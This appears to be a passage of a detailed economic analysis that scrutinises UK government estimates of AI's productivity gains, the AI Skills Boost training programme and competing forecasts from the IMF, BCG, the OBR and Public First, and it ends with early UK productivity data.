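In the explainer, DSIT multiplied 10 million workers by average output of about £77,000 each and assumed that training would raise that output by 1%. This gives £7.7 billion, which DSIT reported as "over £7.5 billion". For the training alone to yield £140 billion a year, those 10 million people would each have to produce about 18% more. If AI makes workers 30% more productive at the tasks they use it for, as the OECD's economists assumed, the course would have to lead every one of them to start using AI for 60% of their work.

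A 1% gain is small by comparison, about 22 minutes in a 37-hour week, but it has to be the average for everyone who takes a course, including people who never use what they learned. The average would reach 1% if, for example, one learner in ten started using AI for a third of their work, with a 30% gain on those tasks, and the other nine worked as before.

Many learners will also have been using AI already. The ONS found in mid-2026 that 55% of people in work used it for their work or education. If the courses helped only the other 45%, DSIT's estimate would fall to about £3.5 billion. That figure is too low if existing users also learn something, but DSIT made no allowance for prior use.

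The £7.5 billion should not be added to the £140 billion, because DSIT's larger estimate already covers gains such as a clerk getting through more work after learning to use a chatbot.

Training could have a bigger effect if it persuaded more firms to adopt AI. DSIT's medium and rapid scenarios differ only in adoption, and the gap between them in 2030 is £24 billion. If the courses alone moved Britain from the medium scenario to the rapid one, they would account for about £24 billion that year, and the other £117 billion would have come without them.

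### Where the 1% comes from

DSIT supported its assumption with two sources, neither of which measures the effect of a course. The first is an IMF note from January 2026, which DSIT cited for the finding that AI skills in the UK are associated with about 7.5–8% higher pay within the same occupation. DSIT assumed 1%, roughly an eighth of that premium, which left a wide margin.

However, a wage premium describes people who have a skill, regardless of how they learned it. An accountant who has spent two years automating her firm's reports may earn 8% more than another accountant, but she may also be more experienced or work for a richer firm. A 20-minute course won't raise the other accountant's pay to the same level.

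The premium may also reflect scarcity. Bellon and colleagues note that it is much higher in the UK than in the United States, which could mean that British employers are competing for too few people with the skill. If 10 million more workers had it, employers would have less reason to pay extra. The skill would still be useful, but multiplying today's premium by 10 million would not give a reliable estimate of the total gain.

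DSIT's second source, *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), covers randomised trials in which one group of workers could use generative AI and another could not. These trials measure the effect of having access to AI, so a course would produce the same gain only for someone who would not otherwise have used it.

The review also warns that such trials often lack realism. Researchers usually choose tasks that suit AI and tell people to use it. In real jobs, workers may not use AI for every task where it would help, according to *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025).

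*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, 2025) describes a more realistic trial, which lasted six months and involved 7,137 office workers in several industries. Half of them got Microsoft's Copilot inside their usual email, document and meeting software, and they were free to ignore it. The study therefore reports both the average effect on everyone offered the tool and the effect on those who used it because of the offer. DSIT needed the first kind of number for its courses, an average that includes the people who ignore them. Dillon also points out that larger gains often require firms to redesign processes and move responsibilities between people, which an employee who has just finished an online module can rarely do.

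*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* by Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026) gives the programme some support. They gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve, some with an AI assistant and some without. AI improved results at every level of education, and the least educated gained the most, which is a good argument for offering help to everybody. But the experiment varied whether people had AI, not whether they were taught to use it. They also concluded that differences in education still affected how well people used the tool, and a short course is unlikely to remove those differences.

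An experiment on training itself would look more like the one in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026). Its design tests each person's performance before and after a randomised stage of self-directed learning, which might last three working days. That is much more than most learners will get from AI Skills Boost, whose 14 recommended courses averaged under three hours each in January.

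### What happened in Google's pilots

The most detailed British evidence on short AI training comes from pilots that Google, one of the programme's partners, launched and presumably paid for. Google and Public First's *AI Works* (2025) describes training for three groups who were less confident with AI than others in their sectors. Public First, a consultancy, did the research and surveyed the groups before the training, straight afterwards and three months later.

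| Group | Training | Daily AI use before | Daily AI use three months later | Replies at three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School staff | A 2.5-hour workshop, then optional online sessions | 19% | 47% | 101 |
| Small business staff | Five one-hour webinars and four shorter sessions, or one full day | 29% | 60% | 94 |
| Union members | Three one-hour sessions | 9% | About three times as high | 103 |

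Across the three groups, the share using AI at least a few times a week rose from 37% to 71%. Among women over 55 it rose from 17% to 56%, though the sample was small.

The pilots had no untrained comparison group, and some of the increase would have happened anyway, though probably only a small part. Public First also polled workers nationally and found that the share using generative AI at work rose from 28% to 34% over roughly the same period. That is a much smaller rise than among the trainees, even allowing for the different questions.

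A more serious problem is that people who had taken to AI were probably more willing to fill in a third survey about it than people who had given up. Public First adjusted the results for the changing mix of school, union and business staff, but that does not correct for people within each group who lost enthusiasm and stopped replying. The report says the work is "not a formal academic study".

The evidence on productivity is weaker than the evidence on use. Trainees estimated that AI was saving them the equivalent of 122 hours a year. *Unlocking the £200 Billion AI Opportunity* (Stanton, 2025), Public First's summary of the findings, credits all 122 hours to the training. But the survey question was about time saved with AI tools in an average week, and some trainees were already saving time that way before the training began.

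A full-time worker puts in about 1,700 hours a year, so 122 hours is roughly 7% of working time. If the savings were proportional to the number of regular users, just under half would come from people who became regular users after the training, which would reduce the gain to about 3.4%. The next table applies these percentages to DSIT's 10 million workers. All rows except the first are independent calculations.

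| Assumption | Gain per trained worker | Gain for 10 million workers |
|---|---|---|
| DSIT's estimate | 1% | £7.7 billion a year |
| Google's pilots, new regular users only | 3.4% | £26 billion a year |
| Google's pilots, all the time saved | 7.2% | £55 billion a year |
| Gain needed to reach £140 billion | 18% | £140 billion a year |

So even the trainees' own estimates, taken at face value and extended to 10 million people, give well under half of £140 billion. They also make DSIT's 1% look fairly modest, although the real figure could be lower than the trainees' estimates and closer to DSIT's. People are poor judges of how much time they save, and saved time doesn't always become extra output. A teacher who plans her lessons faster may go home earlier, which adds nothing to GVA, although Google and Public First reasonably present the saved hours as a benefit to workers' well-being.

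The pilots also offered more support than most people will find online. Trainers adapted the sessions to each group's work, and some learners could get one-to-one help. This support may matter more than the length of the course. In Public First's national polls, more than 80% of workers said they were confident about AI (DSIT's figure of 21% comes from a different question), but most thought it irrelevant to their jobs. If that belief is the main obstacle, a general introduction to chatbots may not address it.

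A public course also cannot give anyone permission to use AI at work. Trainees wanted their employers to reassure them that they could use it, and one union member said the benefit would depend on whether the council allowed AI on a work computer. In the programme's favour, Public First found no significant difference between online and in-person training, so good online courses could reach many people cheaply.

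### Beginners or specialists?

Bellon and colleagues at the IMF welcome the government's short introductory courses, but say they may not be enough to build the skills that firms lack most, which are those of AI engineers, data scientists and the people who fit AI into a company's existing systems. A small firm may need only staff who can use an off-the-shelf chatbot, but an insurer that wants AI to process claims needs somebody to connect it to customer records and keep those records secure.

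The economists simulated the UK economy to see how much this shortage matters. As more firms in the simulation adopt AI, they compete for the same specialists and bid up their pay, which makes adoption more expensive for everyone. The technology itself gets cheaper, so specialists' pay takes up a growing share of the cost of adoption, reaching about 46% by the tenth year.

The economists then supposed that the government expanded training and immigration enough to halve the extra pay AI specialists earn, which they put at 14%. Output would be 0.83 percentage points higher after five years than without the policy, and 1.58 points higher after ten. The five-year gain is worth about £24 billion, based on DSIT's forecast of output for 2030.

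This is three times DSIT's estimate for AI Skills Boost, but it is for a different policy. That policy would require about 27% more AI specialists by the fifth year and 43% more by the tenth, and the IMF paper suggests university programmes, vocational training and easier visas to supply them. The economists assumed that the policy would halve the premium, and did not estimate how many courses or visas that would take.

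The economists' case for government help partly supports free training. A firm that pays to train a specialist may lose her to a competitor, so firms train fewer people than the country needs. The same is true of basic skills, though an employer risks far less on a short online module. The economists are more critical of a change to the Growth and Skills Levy, a charge on large employers that pays for training. The government extended the levy to short courses but stopped funding Master's-level apprenticeships for people aged 22 and over, which could reduce the supply of specialists.

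Larger claims for AI training also tend to concern bigger policies. *AI skills investment could boost the UK economy by £80 billion* (Woollacott, 2026) reported in September on researchers who want a tax credit for employers that train their staff. Their £80 billion estimate covers investment in AI skills generally, so it is little evidence of what a set of free beginner courses could deliver.

### Are the courses any good?

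In the week that DSIT opened the training to every adult, Patel (2026) reported in *AI Skills Hub risks ‘copy and paste of past failure’*, an article for FE Week, that about 60% of the courses listed on the AI Skills Hub charged a fee. Sue Pember of HOLEX, a network of adult education providers, found the site hard to navigate and feared it could become "a marketing tool for selling high-cost courses".

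The complaint about fees applies to the wider directory. The beginner courses that the government chose for AI Skills Boost are free, and so were all but four of the 137 courses from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. But a nervous beginner facing a catalogue of several hundred courses may not know which are free, and these are the people the programme most needs to reach. In March 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked what proportion of the Hub's users came from digitally excluded groups. Lloyd, replying for the government, gave no figure.

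In Patel's article, Phil Smith, the chair of Skills England, defended the choice of courses. He said his agency had worked with technology firms to make sure the courses offered the quality employers need, and that the digital badges would properly recognise what people had learned. Pember replied that it was unclear how the courses matched national standards for digital skills. A badge shows employers that someone has finished a course that meets the Skills England benchmark, but the government has published no evidence on whether badge holders work any better afterwards.

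The reliance on American suppliers has grown since The Pygge mocked it in January. Adobe joined in June, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, welcomed it as a partner in helping people seize new opportunities and businesses adopt AI. Ministers can reasonably argue that people should learn the tools they will use at work, most of which are American. But when British firms pay for those tools, part of the gain goes abroad. Bellon and colleagues likewise say their forecast may overstate the value added in Britain if firms buy AI services from foreign providers.

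Pember's most worrying comparison was with the Skills Toolkit, a website of free digital and numeracy courses that the Department for Education set up in 2020. It cost more than £1 million. FE Week later revealed that officials had counted web hits as "registrations" and some three-minute page visits as "completions". The Office for Statistics Regulation raised concerns, the department stopped publishing the data for a time, and the site closed after two years.

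Nobody has shown that AI Skills Boost counts courses so loosely, but outsiders can't rule it out because DSIT has not published its definition of a completed course.

### Cheap enough to be worth it?

The programme could justify its cost by producing far less than £7.5 billion. Lloyd said in April 2026 that the contract for the Hub had received £4 million, which covers building and running the site, research, outreach to learners and support for businesses. The partners supply their courses free. On DSIT's figures, a 1% gain is worth £770 a year per worker, so a gain of that size among about 5,200 workers for one year would cover the £4 million.

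The learners' time is a much larger cost. An average worker produces about £45 an hour, so if 10 million people each spent three working hours on a course, nearly £1.4 billion of output would be lost. A 1% productivity gain would save each of them about 17 hours a year, which would make up for the lost time in around two months. With a 0.1% gain, it would take nearly two years.

The training has a low cost, but the government's own evidence suggests that a more specific kind may work better. In June 2026 the UK government wrote that help aimed at particular sectors has more effect than economy-wide measures, because sectors face such different obstacles. It also said that businesses learn best from their peers. AI Skills Boost is economy-wide, and its core offer is a list of online courses that people mostly take alone.

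Some partners are trying to add what is missing. ICAEW said the 2026 stage of the programme would focus on basic skills, small firms and the public sector, with events and guided training alongside the online courses.

The government is also testing more practical training on a small scale. The Cabinet Office's *Care workers, women returning to employment and builders* (2026) announced more than £800,000 in November for four projects in Barnsley, South Yorkshire. One will help 140 people at six manufacturing, engineering and construction firms use AI for quotes, tenders and safety paperwork, working from each company's documents. Another will support 20 small businesses. This training is much closer to that in Google's pilots, but far more expensive per person. The Barnsley money is about a fifth of what the Hub contract had received for the whole country.

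### Courses are not people

The latest total seems to be the UK government's April 2026 figure of 1.7 million courses. That would be 17% of the target if each course had gone to a different worker, but many people may have taken several.

The government has not said how many people have taken a course. An MP asked for that number in April, and Narayan replied eight days later that there had not been time to answer before the parliamentary session ended. When asked again in May, DSIT gave only the number of people registered on the Hub.

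The table shows how much depends on the missing number. The last column uses DSIT's assumption of a 1% gain.

| Average courses per person | People trained by April 2026 | Share of the 10 million target | Extra output a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 million | 17% | £1.3 billion |
| 2 | 850,000 | 8.5% | £650 million |
| 3 | 570,000 | 5.7% | £440 million |

Delivery sped up after January. The partners had reported about a million courses in the first seven or eight months, then added 700,000 in roughly three. At the faster pace, the total would reach 10 million courses in spring 2029, well before the deadline. But if people take three courses each on average, training 10 million people would require 30 million courses, which would take until about 2036 at the same pace.

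Registrations on the Hub slowed after the launch publicity. The total rose from just over 2,000 in late January to 55,952 on 19 March, an average of more than 1,000 a day. Over the next five weeks it rose by about 280 a day, to 65,965.

Counting people would be harder than counting courses, but possible. Lloyd told the Lords in February that UK Research and Innovation, the public research funder, is responsible for the data the Hub collects. But the partners hold the records for courses on their own platforms, and one person may have accounts with several partners. The government could ask each partner how many different learners it has had, or include a question about the courses in a national survey.

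It would also need to find out what the training changed. Lloyd said the government would judge value for money by tracking how many people use the Hub and take courses, surveying them about their skills and job prospects, and measuring time and cost savings and AI adoption in organisations. These measures are sensible, but without a comparison group they would have the same weakness as Google's pilots. AI use is rising quickly everywhere, so almost any group of trained workers will be using more of it a year later, whether or not the course helped. Offering guided training to some small firms a few months before others, with the first group chosen by lottery, would show how much of the increase came from the course.

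## How does £140 billion compare with other estimates?

£140 billion is near the middle of the estimates for the UK when they are compared as gains for the single year 2030. The figures from BCG, the IMF and the OBR are lower. Two studies funded by technology companies and an estimate the government used in January 2025 give higher figures. The headline numbers rank differently, mainly because some cover one year and others are ten-year totals.

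### The estimates side by side

Public First produced two of the largest figures. Its *Google’s Impact in the UK 2023* (2023), commissioned by Google, estimated that generative AI could create over £400 billion in value for the economy by 2030. Its *Unlocking the UK’s AI Potential*, commissioned by Microsoft, gave a figure of over £550 billion by 2035.

The UK government launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan on 13 January 2025 with *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025). Ministers said AI could be worth up to an average of £47 billion a year over a decade, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI-fuelled industrial strategy*. In 2026, BCG put the gain at £400 billion to £1 trillion over ten years, and in July Bellon and colleagues at the IMF estimated that output would be 3.26% higher five years after the introduction of AI.

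| Estimate | Funder | Headline figure | Year of effect | Yearly or cumulative | Measure | Gain in 2030 (share of GVA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OBR central forecast | UK government | 0.2 points of annual growth | 2030 | Yearly | Labour productivity | £17 billion (0.6%) |
| BCG | BCG | £400 billion to £1 trillion | 2027–2036 | Ten-year total | Output | £24–61 billion (0.9–2.1%) |
| Bellon and colleagues | IMF | 0.53% | Fifth year | Yearly | TFP | £15 billion (0.5%) |
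| Bellon and colleagues | IMF | 3.26% | Fifth year | Yearly | Output | £93 billion (3.3%) |
| DSIT | UK government | £55–140 billion | 2030 | Yearly | Output | £55–141 billion (1.9–5.0%) |
| Public First for Microsoft | Microsoft | £550 billion | 2035 | Yearly | Output | About £200 billion (7%) |
| UK government, January 2025 | UK government | £47 billion | Each year for a decade | Added every year | Output | £265 billion (9.3%) |
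| Public First for Google | Google | £400 billion | 2030 | Yearly | Output | £400 billion (14%) |

Most figures in the last column are independent calculations using the £2,840 billion baseline for 2030 in DSIT's explainer. They are approximate because the estimates start in different years and use different prices.

### BCG's £1 trillion and the government's £47 billion

BCG's £1 trillion is the sum of ten years' gains, so it is not directly comparable with DSIT's £140 billion. BCG's *AI Productivity Model Methodology Note* sets out an adoption curve, based on how the internet spread in Britain, that rises from 8% of firms in 2026 to 76% in 2036. Using the published formula to split the £1 trillion by year gives about £61 billion in 2030 and £195 billion in 2036. The £400 billion gives £24 billion and £78 billion for the same years.

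BCG's range reflects different ways of using AI. The economy would gain £400 billion if firms everywhere adopted off-the-shelf tools such as chatbots. It would gain £900 billion if six sectors, including finance and information technology, also installed specialised tools and reorganised their work around them, and £1 trillion if twelve sectors did.

BCG's estimates could be too low because they leave out future improvements in AI and any new jobs or industries that AI creates. They could also be too high, because BCG used the upper limit where a single study gave a range of productivity gains. It also took some of its evidence from its own clients' projects, and a consultancy is more likely to write up its successes than its failures.

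The £47 billion figure is about a third of £140 billion but represents a larger gain. The government based it on an IMF estimate that AI could raise productivity by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year. Bloomberg's *IMF Expects UK Economy to Be Big Growth Winner From AI Boom* (2024) gives the IMF's full range as 0.9 to 1.5 points.

The government does not appear to have published its calculation, but £47 billion is 1.5% of £3.1 trillion, roughly Britain's annual GDP, so the figure seems to be the gain from one year of extra growth. Each further year would add about as much again, so annual output would be about £470 billion higher after ten years. On DSIT's baseline, the gain by 2030 would be about £265 billion. If £47 billion were instead the average gain across the decade, AI would be adding about 0.3 points a year to growth, a fifth of the rate the government quoted.

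DSIT's later headline figure of £140 billion is three times the earlier one, but the gain it represents for 2030 is only about half as large.

### Where the £400 billion came from

On the day DSIT announced the £140 billion, Smith of Skills England and executives from Google and LinkedIn were still citing £400 billion. The LinkedIn executive, quoted in the UK Government press release, called the £400 billion "productive capacity gains" and gave no date or source.

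Smith's figure comes from a July 2023 study for Google, though LinkedIn may have had a separate source. Bdaily's *Artificial intelligence to boost UK economy by £400bn* (2023) noted that the study did not account for the effect on some jobs and businesses. Eighteen months after the study came out, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* adopted the figure, citing the study by title in a footnote. In October 2025 Skills England issued the UK government's *Help for UK businesses to fill £400bn AI skills gap*, which credited only the Action Plan. Smith's January 2026 post gave no source, so his readers could not tell that the figure came from research for one of the companies supplying the courses.

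Skills England also changed Public First's estimate of "over" £400 billion to "up to" £400 billion. In its headline, the agency presented the whole benefit of AI as the size of a skills gap, which Google's later research does not support. In 2025 Stanton wrote that half of the £400 billion depended on getting the workforce to use AI.

Stanton also described the £400 billion as annual, and the original report's arithmetic is consistent with this. Public First equated the gain with growth of 2.6% a year. Raising Britain's annual output by £400 billion over six or seven years would take extra growth of between 2.1% and 2.4% a year, which is close to Public First's figure. If £400 billion were the total gain across all those years, a little over 0.5% a year would be enough. The £400 billion can therefore be compared with DSIT's £140 billion, and is nearly three times as large.

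Public First says that Google supplied no additional data and does not endorse the estimates. Public First's method also resembles the OECD's. It gave a language model descriptions of 17,000 work tasks and asked how likely AI was to cut the time each one takes by at least half. It then added up the results by occupation and converted them from American jobs to British ones. Using a language model to rate the abilities of language models has precedent, since the work behind the OECD's exposure ratings also tested this, but someone should still check the ratings.

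The more serious weakness is that outsiders can't repeat Public First's calculation. Its methods appendix gives only the time AI would take to have its full effect, 10 to 20 years, and not the adoption curve that produces £400 billion by 2030, whereas DSIT published every equation.

Public First's later study for Microsoft also suggests that its £400 billion estimate for Google is too high. The study assumed that AI would take about 20 years to spread, along an S-curve starting in 2022. On a standard curve of that length, well under half of the study's £550 billion gain for 2035 would arrive by 2030. That would be roughly £200 billion, half the Google estimate for the same year. The same curve fits the study's statement that a rollout five years longer would reduce the 2035 gain by over £150 billion. The £200 billion may include gains from cloud computing, because the study's summary attributes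 the £550 billion to AI and cloud computing together, while a later passage attributes it to AI alone.

Public First's *Google's Economic Impact in the UK* (2026) also gives a figure of £140 billion, but it is unrelated to DSIT's. It is the economic activity that Google's products, including Search, Maps and advertising, supported in 2025, up from £118 billion in 2023. It measures activity connected with these products rather than an increase in national output. For the 2023 figure, Public First assumed that each £1 a business spent on Google's search adverts produced £8 of benefit, most of it from people clicking on ordinary search results.

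### How the IMF's model works

The IMF's estimate is the best independent check on DSIT's because Bellon and colleagues modelled firms deciding whether AI is worth buying, rather than taking an adoption rate from the history of phones or electricity.

The model divides the economy into 100 sectors according to how much of their work AI could do, and each sector's work into tasks. Firms switch a task to AI if that would cost less than the wages they pay for it, starting with the tasks that offer the largest savings. The cost of adopting AI falls in a straight line to a fifth of its starting level over 17 years, so more tasks become worth switching each year.

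To match the model to the real world, the economists assumed that AI reduces the cost of a task by 27%, the average from experiments in customer service, writing and coding. They based the eventual scale of adoption on the automation of routine work between 1980 and 2014, when the share of British national income going to the owners of capital rose by about 10 percentage points. They assumed that AI would have the same effect in half the time.

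Bellon and colleagues find that TFP is 0.53% higher and output 3.26% higher after five years, rising to 1.40% and 7.96% after ten. If the fifth year is 2030, 3.26% of DSIT's baseline is about £93 billion, between DSIT's slow and medium scenarios. The IMF paper values a 2.72% loss of output at £82 billion a year, which implies a somewhat larger economy than DSIT's baseline. On that basis, the full 3.26% gain would be about £98 billion.

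The output gain is six times the TFP gain because of investment. Suppose an insurer pays a clerk £100 to process some claims, and AI can do the same work for £73 in computing and software. The clerk moves to another job and produces something else worth £100. National output rises by £100, but this requires £73 of extra capital. TFP includes only the remaining £27, which the extra capital does not explain.

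In this example, output rises nearly four times as much as TFP. The difference is larger in the model because AI also raises the return on capital, which encourages firms to invest more.

As with DSIT's estimate, the output figure in this example would be too high if the clerk didn't find equally productive work. Bellon and colleagues leave out that possibility. The figure would also be too high if the insurer rented its AI from an American company, because much of the £73 would then go abroad and Britain might keep little more than the £27. For a country that buys most of its AI from foreign suppliers, the real gain could be well below £93 billion.

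The estimate is also sensitive to the price of AI. In one test, the economists raised the cost of adopting foreign AI by 25%, as might happen if a supplier gained more market power or another government restricted exports. The output gain after five years fell from 3.26% to 0.54%. With a 40% increase, the near-term gain disappeared. The insurer example shows roughly why. A 25% increase raises the £73 cost to £91, which leaves little reason to switch, and a 40% increase raises it to £102, which is more than the clerk costs.

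The IMF's main scenario assumes that AI keeps getting cheaper, and the paper cites evidence that the cost of using models has been falling by about 90% a year. It also assumes that the government has already dealt with slow planning decisions, expensive energy and the shortage of finance for growing companies. The £93 billion therefore depends on reforms that Britain has not finished. However, the scenario assumes that uncertainty about regulation stays at its current level, and halving it would add another 1.24% to output after five years, or about £35 billion.

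### Why the estimates differ so much

Bellon and colleagues found estimates of AI's effect on total factor productivity in advanced economies ranging from less than 1% to 35% over a decade. In the underlying studies, the share of tasks AI could help with ranges from 23% to 80%, and the gain on each task from 15% to 55%.

Daron Acemoglu's estimate for the United States is near the bottom of the range. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he started with about 20% of tasks exposed to AI. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for only about a quarter of those within ten years, a share he took from research on image-recognition systems. That left about 5% of all work. He used the same 27% saving as the IMF but applied it only to labour costs, which reduced the saving on the whole task to about 15%.

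The table compares his inputs with those in the OECD economists' version of his method, using the simplified two-sector calculation for the UK.

| | Acemoglu, United States | OECD medium scenario, UK |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI takes on over ten years | About 5% | About 20% |
| Saving on each of those tasks | About 15% | 30% |
| TFP gain over ten years | About 0.7% | About 6% |

The OECD's result is more than eight times as large because it is based on four times as many tasks and twice the saving on each. A gain of 0.7% in Britain would be worth only about £20 billion a year by 2034, before any extra investment.

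The number of tasks Acemoglu assumed now looks too low. AI has become so much cheaper since his paper that many more tasks should be worth giving to it, and language models suit a wider range of office work than image recognition does. His treatment of savings is harder to dismiss. A solicitor who drafts a contract 30% faster still needs the same office and insurance, so the firm's total costs fall by less than 30%.

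BCG's estimate is lower even though it has 76% of firms using AI by 2036, compared with 60% by 2034 in the OECD's rapid scenario. This is because it assumes a smaller gain per worker in most sectors and starts counting two years later.

How each estimate treats investment matters more. To get from TFP to labour productivity, the OECD's economists multiply by about 1.5 and BCG by 1.75. In the IMF's model, output rises by about six times as much as TFP. The IMF and DSIT therefore reach similar amounts for 2030 but disagree about how AI makes the country richer. Bellon and colleagues expect a small gain in efficiency and a lot of new capital. The OECD's medium scenario has a TFP gain about four times as large after ten years, with more ordinary investment. The similarity between £93 billion and £117 billion therefore supports DSIT's figure less than it first appears to.

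Innovation could make all of these estimates too low. When AI speeds up existing tasks, output rises to a higher level and growth then returns to normal. If AI also helps researchers develop new medicines, materials or software faster, growth could stay higher for as long as those discoveries continue. An extra half a percentage point of growth a year would make the economy about 5% larger after ten years, and about 10% larger after twenty, than it would otherwise have been.

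None of the UK estimates in the first table clearly measures this effect. The Action Plan said the £400 billion would come partly from "enhancing innovation", but Public First calculated it from time saved on existing tasks. The omission probably matters less for 2030 than for later decades, because a discovery usually takes years to become a product that many firms use.

### What each estimate is good for

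A chancellor setting taxes should use the OBR's figure, because it is the only one in the table meant as a forecast. The others describe what AI could add under certain conditions. BCG says its model is "not a GDP forecast", and Bellon and colleagues say much the same about theirs.

The IMF's model is most useful for comparing policies. Its exact percentages could easily be wrong, but the same errors affect every policy, so the ranking is more reliable than the amounts. In the model, clearer regulation adds more to output after five years than an expansion of specialist skills, and subsidies for buying AI lose much of their effect over time because cost stops being the main obstacle as the technology gets cheaper.

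BCG's scenarios can help a government decide where to focus. Moving six sectors from simple AI tools to deeper use adds £500 billion over the decade, while doing the same in six more adds only £100 billion. But BCG sells advice on deeper adoption, and the £500 billion figure depends partly on its own client cases. The government needs independent evidence before it spends much money on the basis of these scenarios.

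DSIT's range is suitable for showing how much economic output could depend on firms adopting AI widely, provided that anyone quoting it gives both ends of the range and the year, as the UK government did in June 2026.

Public First's £400 billion estimate was a reasonable early attempt to show how much office work generative AI might affect, when few UK estimates existed. It is a poor basis for official claims in 2026 because the government has a lower estimate with a published method. Acemoglu's figure is better suited to testing optimistic claims than to predicting the result. Anyone who expects a much larger gain should be able to say whether it comes from more tasks, bigger savings, more investment or faster innovation.

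## Is there any sign of the gain in UK data so far?

British firms say AI has raised their productivity by about 0.5% over three years, slightly more than DSIT's slow scenario implies. National productivity also grew quickly in 2026, but nobody can yet say how much of that growth came from AI. Even in the rapid scenario, the gain so far would be too small to detect in official statistics.

### How much should AI have added by 2026?

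The table applies DSIT's equations to 2026 and subtracts the gain they already give for 2024. All its figures are independent calculations.

| Scenario | Added to output, 2024–2026 | In pounds | Added to growth in 2026 | Added to growth in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.29% | £8 billion | 0.16 points | 0.3 points |
| Medium | 0.61% | £16 billion | 0.34 points | 0.8 points |
| Rapid | 0.72% | £19 billion | 0.41 points | 1.1 points |

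Nobody can observe what output would have been without AI, so economists look for growth above the normal trend. But a change in energy prices or interest rates can easily move output by more than 0.7%. Measurement error is also large compared with the gain. According to the ONS's *GDP first quarterly estimate, UK*, the first estimate of a quarter's growth differs from the final one, published three years later, by an average of 0.27 percentage points. In the rapid scenario, AI adds only about 0.1 points to quarterly growth.

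### Productivity growth in 2026

The national productivity figures are no longer weak. In November the ONS reported that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.5% higher than a year earlier, and output per worker was 2.0% higher. Excluding the pandemic, this was the fastest growth in output per worker since early 2018.

Over the two years to that quarter, output per worker rose by about 3.6% and output per hour by about 6.7%. Either rise could easily include the rapid scenario's 0.7% gain from AI, but both could also have happened without any gain from AI. For example, a firm raises its output per worker when it cuts its least productive jobs because demand is weak.

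The figures depend heavily on how the ONS measures hours. For many years it relied on the Labour Force Survey, which asks people how many hours they have worked. *Introducing our improved measure of productivity* (Taylor, 2026) explains that the survey increasingly overstated average hours, so growth in output per hour looked weaker than it was. The ONS now starts from people's usual hours, checks them against an annual survey of earnings and hours, and adjusts for holidays, sickness and other absences.

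The new method raised the estimate of growth in output per hour between 2009 and 2019 from 0.7% to 1.3% a year. That revision of 0.6 percentage points a year is larger than the effect of AI in the OECD's slow scenario.

The next table compares the new method with the two older ones. In the last row, the older figures come from the ONS's earlier release, and the new figure also reflects later revisions to output.

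| | New method | Payroll data | Labour Force Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker, third quarter of 2026, compared with 2019 | +5.6% | +5.5% | +2.6% |
| Output per hour, third quarter of 2026, compared with 2019 | +8.8% | Not given | +3.4% |
| Output per hour, second quarter of 2026, compared with a year earlier | +1.7% | +0.7% | −0.2% |

Payroll data count workers reliably but not their hours. The Productivity Institute's *Q2 2026* points out that the ONS had to multiply the payroll count by average hours from the Labour Force Survey, so the payroll measure of output per hour had the same flaw.

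McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles warn in *Q3 2026* against mixing the old and new series, because a difference in method can then look like a change in productivity. Someone who compared an old estimate for 2024 with a new one for 2026 could mistake the revision for a productivity gain from AI.

The new figures are still "official statistics in development" and so far cover only the economy as a whole. The ONS plans to publish figures by industry on 4 March 2027, which will be a better test because AI should have helped finance and information technology much more than construction.

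### Sellers of AI and users of AI

The clearest trace of AI in the GDP figures is the growth of companies that sell it. Output in computer programming and consultancy rose 4.4% in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *UK GDP Growth Reaches 0.7% as Computer Programming Output Rises* (2026), and the industry contributed more than any other to GDP growth in 2026. Grant Fitzner, the ONS's chief economist, said businesses linked to AI had helped, according to Xinhua's *UK GDP up 0.7 pct in Q3* (2026). The ONS added that it could not measure by how much.

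DSIT's £140 billion is supposed to come mainly from businesses that buy AI systems. If an insurer pays a British software firm £100,000 to build an AI system for claims, the software firm's output rises straight away and the national accounts record an investment, whether or not the claims department gets faster. The gain in DSIT's model depends on the department getting faster.

The Bank of England also sees AI supporting demand through business investment and services that companies sell to each other, but expects this support to fade. Its governor, Andrew Bailey, warned in November that investors may be counting on gains that come late or never, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (2026).

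### What firms report

Most of the British evidence on AI users comes from surveys of executives. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues asked about AI in the Decision Maker Panel, a monthly Bank of England survey. The British sample was 2,000 firms, according to the Bank's slides.

The executives reported how AI had affected their firm's sales per employee over the past three years, choosing from no effect, a rise or fall of up to 5%, or a rise or fall of more than 5%. In the UK, 89% chose no effect. The average gain was just under 0.3%, much the same as in the United States and Germany.

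That average is approximate. The researchers counted every small gain as 2.5% and every large one as 7.5%, so a firm that gained 20% would count as 7.5%. A manager who thought AI had added half a per cent might have chosen either "no effect" or a small gain. Sales per employee can also overstate the benefit because sales, unlike GVA, are measured before subtracting what a firm pays its AI supplier.

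The differences between industries give more support to the OECD's method. British firms in information and communications reported a gain of 0.8%, and those in professional and scientific services reported 0.5%. These are among the industries where the OECD found the most tasks AI could speed up.

By autumn 2026, firms on the same panel were reporting a larger gain of about 0.5% over three years, according to *Half a per cent in three years* (Heaton, 2026), a technology adviser's commentary on the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026). The Bank converted this to between 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points a year since early 2024, and concluded that there was "only evidence of a modest AI-driven rise" in productivity growth.

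Extending DSIT's equations back a year, to cover roughly the same three years, gives a gain of 0.4% in the slow scenario, 0.8% in the medium one and nearly 1% in the rapid one. The firms' estimate is therefore closest to the slow scenario, which produces the £55 billion at the bottom of DSIT's range.

All of these figures are managers' opinions. Yotzov and colleagues show that the panel's answers about total sales and employment closely follow the national statistics, which is a good reason to trust those answers. But while managers can look up last year's sales in the accounts, they have no record of what sales would have been without AI.

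### What company accounts show

Yotzov and colleagues also matched the British firms to their published accounts. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to linking AI use with measured output per worker in the UK. Firms that used AI had higher value added per employee, even after the researchers allowed for industry, size, pay and the age of the directors. Firms whose productivity had grown faster in 2025 were also more likely to use AI.

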